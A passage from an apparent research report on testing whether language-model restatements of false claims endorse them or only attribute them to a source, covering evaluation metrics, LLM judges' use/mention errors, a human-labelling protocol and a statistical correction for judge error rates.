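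The 2023 results also support using the scores as a rough guide to quality. CACN scored highest on both METEOR and BERTScore, followed by a plainly prompted GPT-3 and then BART, and human raters ranked them in the same order on all five qualities. The comparison covers only three systems, but this much agreement would not usually occur by chance.

Similarity to fact-checkers' wording also helps match a claim to earlier fact-checks, so a score that discourages extra words about who denounced whom is appropriate for that task.

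METEOR is a translation score, and it causes trouble in claim normalisation because the references there differ from the source on purpose. If a French article reports that a minister said something, a good English translation does too, and METEOR will penalise a system that leaves the minister out. In claim normalisation, the fact-checker has often already removed the speaker from the reference, so METEOR penalises a system that keeps the speaker.

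A developer who wanted attributed restatements could solve part of this problem by rewriting the references. If the reference were "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer", the bare restatement would match only five of its nine words, and its METEOR score would fall from 0.996 to 0.579. But "A clinic reveals that root canal treatment causes cancer" would still score 0.882, because it differs by only one word. "A clinic says that root canal treatment never causes cancer", which reverses what the clinic said, would score 0.984.

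## Tests that can detect endorsement

Whether a restatement endorses a false claim depends on who the text presents as vouching for the claim. Linguists and content moderation researchers have developed several tests that can help show this, though mostly for other purposes. Each test misses some cases, so it makes sense to combine them.

### Labelling who is committed to what

The most direct method is to label who vouches for each statement in a text. Annotators did this for FactBank, a collection of news texts from 2009. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) explains the method with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer of that sentence vouches only for the company having said something. The phasing out is labeled "unknown" from the writer's point of view and "true" from the company's.

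These labels distinguish sentences that look almost identical. In "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer", the claim is labeled true for the clinic and unknown for the author. With "reveals" instead of "says", it is labeled true for both, and with "falsely claims", it is labeled false for the author.

Most similar collections record only the author's commitment, which is enough to detect endorsement but not to check whether a restatement names the right speaker. One of them, CommitmentBank, covers clauses inside negations, questions, conditionals and sentences with words such as "may", as Jhang (2026) describes in *Hearsay or Fact?* Its annotators rated only the clause that follows a verb, so they would have had nothing to rate in "The cancer risk of root canals alarms patients."

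Murzaku and Rambow asked seven language models to reproduce FactBank's labels without training on them. The best F1 score for the author's commitment was 78.9 out of 100, from OpenAI's o1. For the commitment of quoted speakers, the best was only 25.3, from DeepSeek-R1.

The second score is less bad than it looks, because a model got credit only if it found the right event, named the right speaker and chose the right label. Of the 326 errors by DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers classified, 150 were about which words counted as events, 123 were wrong speakers and only 53 were wrong labels. A developer looking for one known claim can avoid the first kind of error by putting the claim in the prompt. The speaker errors matter more here. The model often named the author instead of the person quoted, and a judge that does this will report endorsement where there is only attribution. All seven models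 date from early 2025 or before.

### Inferring Y from "X said Y"

An easier test is to give a model the sentence "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" and ask whether it follows that the treatment causes cancer. The model should answer no, but it should answer yes if "reveals" replaces "says". This tests how a model interprets such sentences, so it can help a developer choose a judge, but it doesn't show how the model words claims in its own writing.

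People don't apply strict logic to such sentences either. Jhang cites a 2019 experiment by Ross and Pavlick on 137 verbs, in which both people and BERT, an early language model, tended to treat the claim after the verb as true.

Jhang ran a related experiment on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model estimated how likely a statement was, then estimated it again in a separate conversation with one more piece of information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less strongly if people are splashing water at a festival nearby. The added information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 configurations, it moved the estimates in the expected direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. In 13 of them, the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the information began with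 "Someone said that".

An anonymous report therefore counted as evidence, though weaker evidence than a stated fact. This is reasonable, because somebody's word is usually some evidence. To test for endorsement, then, a developer should ask a judge what the writer of a text asserts, not how likely the claim seems after reading it.

A model's knowledge of whether a claim is true can also distort its judgment of whether a speaker believes it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten open models whether the speaker of statements such as "I believe that X" believed X. The right answer doesn't depend on whether X is true, but with one verb the models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones, and with another they were 14 points less accurate. The expressions tested included "was told" and "read online", which are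 common in posts. A developer can avoid this distortion in a probe by using invented claims, such as that a non-existent drug causes hair loss, but the judge will later have to assess real ones.

### Stance toward the false claim

Stance classification sorts texts by whether they support a given claim, oppose it or do neither. Any chat model can do this from a short prompt. A restatement that supports the false claim endorses it. However, a stance label can't distinguish a restatement that corrects the claim without mentioning that anyone made it from one that reports the claim and then corrects it. "Root canal treatment does not cause cancer" and "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer. It does not" both oppose the claim.

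The most relevant recent evidence comes from Zhang, Peng and Loftin's *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models applied one rule at a time to the same texts. One rule covered offensive wording and excluded mild, joking or quoted uses, but the models often flagged these anyway. Another covered harmful intention on the part of a text's author and excluded quotation, criticism and neutral reporting, so it is the closest of the rules to a test for endorsement.

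To get reference labels, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on several qualities. A text counted as harmful in intention only if it had a harmful theme, its author approved of what it described, and its approval score was more than 2 points above its score for neutrality or distance. Comparing the two scores makes sense because a writer can quote a harmful sentence with approval or with disgust.

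On a set of online comments, Gemini matched the reference label for 92% of texts but found only 25% of those with harmful intent. GPT-5.2 matched 91% and found 33%. Harmful intent was rare in that set, so a model could be right most of the time by always answering "safe". On a set from OpenAI, Gemini found 80% of the harmful texts and GPT-5.2 found 90%. The reference labels came from a model, so these figures measure agreement with that model more than accuracy. Even so, they show that a judge's error rate on one set of texts doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another.

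### Taking mention for use

In an early study, Gligorić and colleagues measured how often a judge confuses a false claim with a reply to it. They collected false and hateful posts, each with a reply that opposed it, and asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the objectionable language or only mentioned it. On misinformation, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 23.44% of the replies and use for mention in 3.89% of the original posts. GPT-3.5-turbo misclassified 8.05% of the replies but nearly half of the false posts, so it was no better as a judge.

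The confusion also affected misinformation detection. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each text was misinformation, it wrongly said yes to 10.21% of the replies. The rate was 16.03% among replies it had misclassified as use and 4.2% among those it had recognised as mentions. GPT-4 misjudged 25% of the replies that contained quotation marks and 9.84% of the others, though only about 20 replies seem to have contained them. It did better when a reply contained words such as "fake" or "lying", and worse when it contained words such as "vaccine", "therapy" or "please". GPT-4 recognised forceful opposition more easily than calm correction, which is the kind of opposition a good summary contains.

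Gligorić and colleagues then rewrote the misinformation prompt to include definitions of use and mention, an explanation that repeating a falsehood to debunk it is not misinformation, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's error rate on the replies fell from 10.21% to 4.18%, while the share of false posts that it caught fell only slightly, from 91.98% to 89.57%. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the same changes removed 73% of the false alarms, but the model also caught 27% fewer false posts. The researchers tested these prompts only on detecting misinformation and hate speech, so it is unknown how far they would have reduced the 23.44%.

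The definitions in the original prompt also leave out neutral reports. "Use" covers deceiving people or implying that the misinformation is true, while "mention" covers quoting it to show a lack of support or to oppose it. "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" fits neither definition. A judge with only those two options has to guess, so a prompt for restatements needs a third.

Newer models may have solved the easier part of the problem. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 416 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, most of them in pairs that differ only in how they frame the same material. They gave a model credit for a pair only if it got both sentences right. This standard is stricter than scoring each sentence separately. On one set, their best simple classifier got about 93% of the sentences right but only 82% of the pairs.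 A leading language model got all 416 sentences right, but Yadav and Bhardwaj call this an optimistic ceiling because the model had been exposed to the design of the test.

Their labels don't separate reporting from endorsing, though. In their main example, the sentence labelled misogynistic means "She was called" followed by a slur, which on its face only reports an insult. The other sentence in the pair means that calling a woman by that word is wrong. A model could label both correctly just by checking for condemnation. A test for endorsement could still usefully copy the pairing, with "A clinic says that" in one sentence and "A clinic reveals that" in the other.

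A judge that can't distinguish reporting a false claim from endorsing it can mislead a study, as happened in Rodrigues (2026), *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. The study used teams of three AI agents that planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some runs, every agent received everything its teammates wrote. A GPT-4o-mini judge, told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, measured an error rate of 0.554 with this sharing and 0.289 without it. Rodrigues originally concluded that sharing spread false information. But the judge had also counted statements that correctly reported a teammate's error, such as a planner writing that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona.

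Rodrigues withdrew the conclusion and had three other models label the same 1,832 outputs again. For each of six facts, the judges chose between four labels: asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly, or absent. The rate at which wrong values are mentioned is then the sum of two parts:

mentioned = asserted + attributed

Sharing raised the attributed part by 0.220. The asserted part changed by −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to 0.004), so there was no sign that the agents had adopted the error. Of 50 outputs by teammates in the shared runs, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and none asserted it.

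The three judges agreed fairly well, but they could all make the same mistake, and Rodrigues has not yet obtained human labels. In later trials with two Claude models as judges, the difference in assertions was −0.051 when both had to agree and +0.016 when either was enough. Whether sharing seemed to reduce or increase false assertions therefore depended on the rule for settling disagreements.

### A list of 27 reporting words

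A program can also look for reporting verbs directly, which takes almost no compute. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a list of 27 words, including "said", "claimed", "denied", "alleged" and "revealed", to check whether sentences keep their attribution when a model splits them into single claims. Other checks often miss lost attribution. In one of the paper's examples, a method called FactScore turned a report that people "said they thought" something into a plainer statement of their belief.

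The list contains "claimed" but not "claims", and "said" but not "says", so no word in "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" is on it. Tran and colleagues point out that it also lacks "tweeted" and "posted", which matter for work on social media. The list does contain "added", so a plain search would wrongly find a reporting verb in "Added sugar causes cancer".

A developer can fill the gaps in the list in an afternoon, but a longer list would still detect only whether a reporting verb is present. The list includes both "claimed" and "revealed", so a model could replace one with the other and still pass. Tran and colleagues also used an entailment model for this check, and report coverage of 0.98 to 0.99 with the model and 0.95 to 0.97 with the list. They cite an appendix for a comparison of the two methods, but it contains only the list.

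Sorting the verbs by how strongly they imply truth would help more, though context can override the ranking. "Knew" usually implies truth, but *Belief in the Machine* (2024) gives the example "I knew I was going to die out there", from someone who evidently survived. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that the weaker verb "thinks" biased both people and language models toward attributing a false belief, perhaps because it suggests that the person is wrong. A verb list is best used to pick out restatements of false posts for closer reading, particularly those with no reporting verb and those with "reveals", "confirms" or "shows".

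### Paired sources and human readers

The tests so far examine one restatement at a time. To find out whether a model treats false claims differently from true ones, a researcher has to give it both in otherwise identical sources, as Zahraei and colleagues did with their paired documents. The same design works for endorsement if the researcher compares the shares of false and true claims that the model endorses. The researcher should report both shares, because the difference is zero whether a model endorses every claim or attributes every claim to its source. Writing the pairs takes time, and it is hard to make a convincing true version of a post whose tone depends on an outrageous claim.

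None of these methods involves the people who will read the restatement. A researcher can show each person one version, without the original post, and ask three different things:

- **"Does the writer say that root canals cause cancer, or that somebody else says so?"** The answer shows whether readers notice the attribution.
- **"Does the writer present it as true?"** This comes closest to endorsement.
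- **"Do you think that root canals cause cancer?"** This measures persuasion, and it needs a comparison group that has not read the claim.

A reader study needs about 390 readers per version to reliably distinguish a version that 50% of readers take as an endorsement from one that 40% do. Researchers can afford that when choosing between two formats, but not when checking thousands of outputs.

### A protocol for one restatement

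The methods above can be reduced to questions that a person or a model judge answers about each restatement. As in Liu's work, separate questions cover whether the output contains, rejects or endorses the claim. Another covers whether the output attributes the claim to a source.

1. Write out the false claim in full, and note exactly what the reader will receive, including any label or rating.
2. Read the source before the output. Does its author endorse the claim, report it or reject it? If somebody else makes the claim, who?
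3. Does the complete claim appear in the output, even under a "not" or inside a quotation? (Presence)
4. Does the output say who makes the claim, and whom does it name? (Attribution)
5. Does the output say in its own voice that the claim is false? (Rejection)
6. Does the output assert or presuppose the claim in its own voice? If adding "but this is false" produces nonsense, it does. (Endorsement)
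7. Compare the output with the source. Has the speaker, the strength of the claim or the author's attitude changed?

The first four outputs in the table restate a clinic's post that reads, "Root canal treatment causes cancer. Book a consultation today." The fifth restates the CLAN counterspeech post, whose author attacks Hope4Cancer for making the claim.

| Output | Source's stance | Presence | Attribution | Rejection | Endorsement | Comparison with the source |
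|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Root canal treatment causes cancer." | Endorses | Yes | None | No | Yes | Same claim; the speaker is missing |
| "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer." | Endorses | Yes | The clinic | No | No | Accurate |
| "A clinic reveals that root canal treatment causes cancer." | Endorses | Yes | The clinic | No | Yes | Right speaker; the verb adds the writer's own support |
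| "Root canal treatment does not cause cancer." | Endorses | Yes | None | Yes | No | Silent correction |
| "The post claims that root canal treatment causes cancer." | Rejects | Yes | The post's author | No | No | Wrong speaker; the author opposed the claim |

All five cases contain the claim, so a test that checks only for its presence would not distinguish them. A test that checks only for endorsement would flag two cases but miss the silent correction and the misreported counterspeech, which only a comparison with the source can detect.

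Some silent corrections are even harder to detect. If a post recommends putting infants to sleep on their stomachs and the output changes this to their backs, the false claim doesn't appear, and the answers to questions 3 to 6 are all no. An output that omits the subject gets the same answers, so the person or model comparing the output with the post has to notice that the output changed the recommendation.

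Question 1 matters when the output is a normalised claim, because the answer to question 6 depends on whether the reader also sees a label or rating. An endorsement rate is meaningful only if the study states what the reader receives.

A model judge should answer the questions separately and quote the words that support each answer, as Rodrigues required for wrong values. The quotations let a person check the judge's work much faster.

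### Correcting for a judge's errors

Even a good judge will sometimes mistake an attributed claim for an endorsed one, and these errors can badly distort the measured rate of endorsement.

Suppose a model judge reads 1,000 restatements of false posts and marks 35% of them as endorsing the claim. People then label a random 200 of the 1,000 without seeing the judge's answers.

| Invented counts | People: endorses | People: does not endorse | Total |
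|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: endorses** | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| **Judge: does not endorse** | 2 | 128 | 130 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The judge raised a false alarm on 32 of the 160 restatements that endorse nothing, so its false-alarm rate is 20%. It missed 2 of the 40 that do endorse the claim, a miss rate of 5%. The rate that the judge reports mixes correct detections with false alarms:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

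Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, the share of false claims the model endorsed is (0.35 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20, or 20%. The judge's figure of 35% was nearly twice as high.

False alarms distort the measured rate most when endorsement is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 restatements endorsed the claim, the same judge would correctly mark 19 of them and wrongly mark 196 of the other 980. The measured rate would be 21.5%, although the true rate was 2%. The correction can also produce a negative rate, as it would by turning a measured 18% into about −3%. A negative result usually means that the error rates came from too small a sample or from different material.

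A researcher can also use the same labels to estimate endorsements separately among the restatements the judge marked and those it did not. People confirmed 38 of the 70 marked restatements as endorsements and found 2 endorsements among the 130 unmarked ones. Applied to all 1,000 restatements, these rates give 350 × 38/70 = 190 endorsements among the marked ones and 650 × 2/130 = 10 among the rest, which again makes 200. This method still works if the researcher deliberately has people label more of the marked restatements, where most of the uncertainty lies, whereas the first formula would then need extra weighting.

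The judge reduces the need for human labels only modestly. If the 1,000 restatements are a sample of what the model writes, the 200 human labels alone give a rate of 20%, plus or minus 5.5 points. Adding the judge's 1,000 answers narrows the margin to about 4.6 points. Having people label 138 marked restatements and 62 unmarked ones, instead of a random 200, would narrow it further, to about 3.9 points.

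Comparisons between models need more care, because the judge may make more errors on one model than on another. For example, two models might each endorse 200 of 1,000 false claims, but the first attributes the other 800 to a speaker while the second omits them. If the judge misses 5% of endorsements and mistakes a quarter of attributed claims, but no omitted ones, for endorsements, the measured endorsement rate will be 39% for the first model and 19% for the second. The first model would appear to endorse twice as many claims because it attributed claims instead of omitting them. Subtracting an average false-alarm rate from both results would not change the gap, so people have to label a separate sample for each model.

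The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. The labelers need definitions that separate reporting from endorsing, and at least two of them should label each restatement independently. If they often disagree about sentences like "A clinic confirms that root canal treatment causes cancer", their instructions need a rule for "confirms" before anyone calculates a rate.
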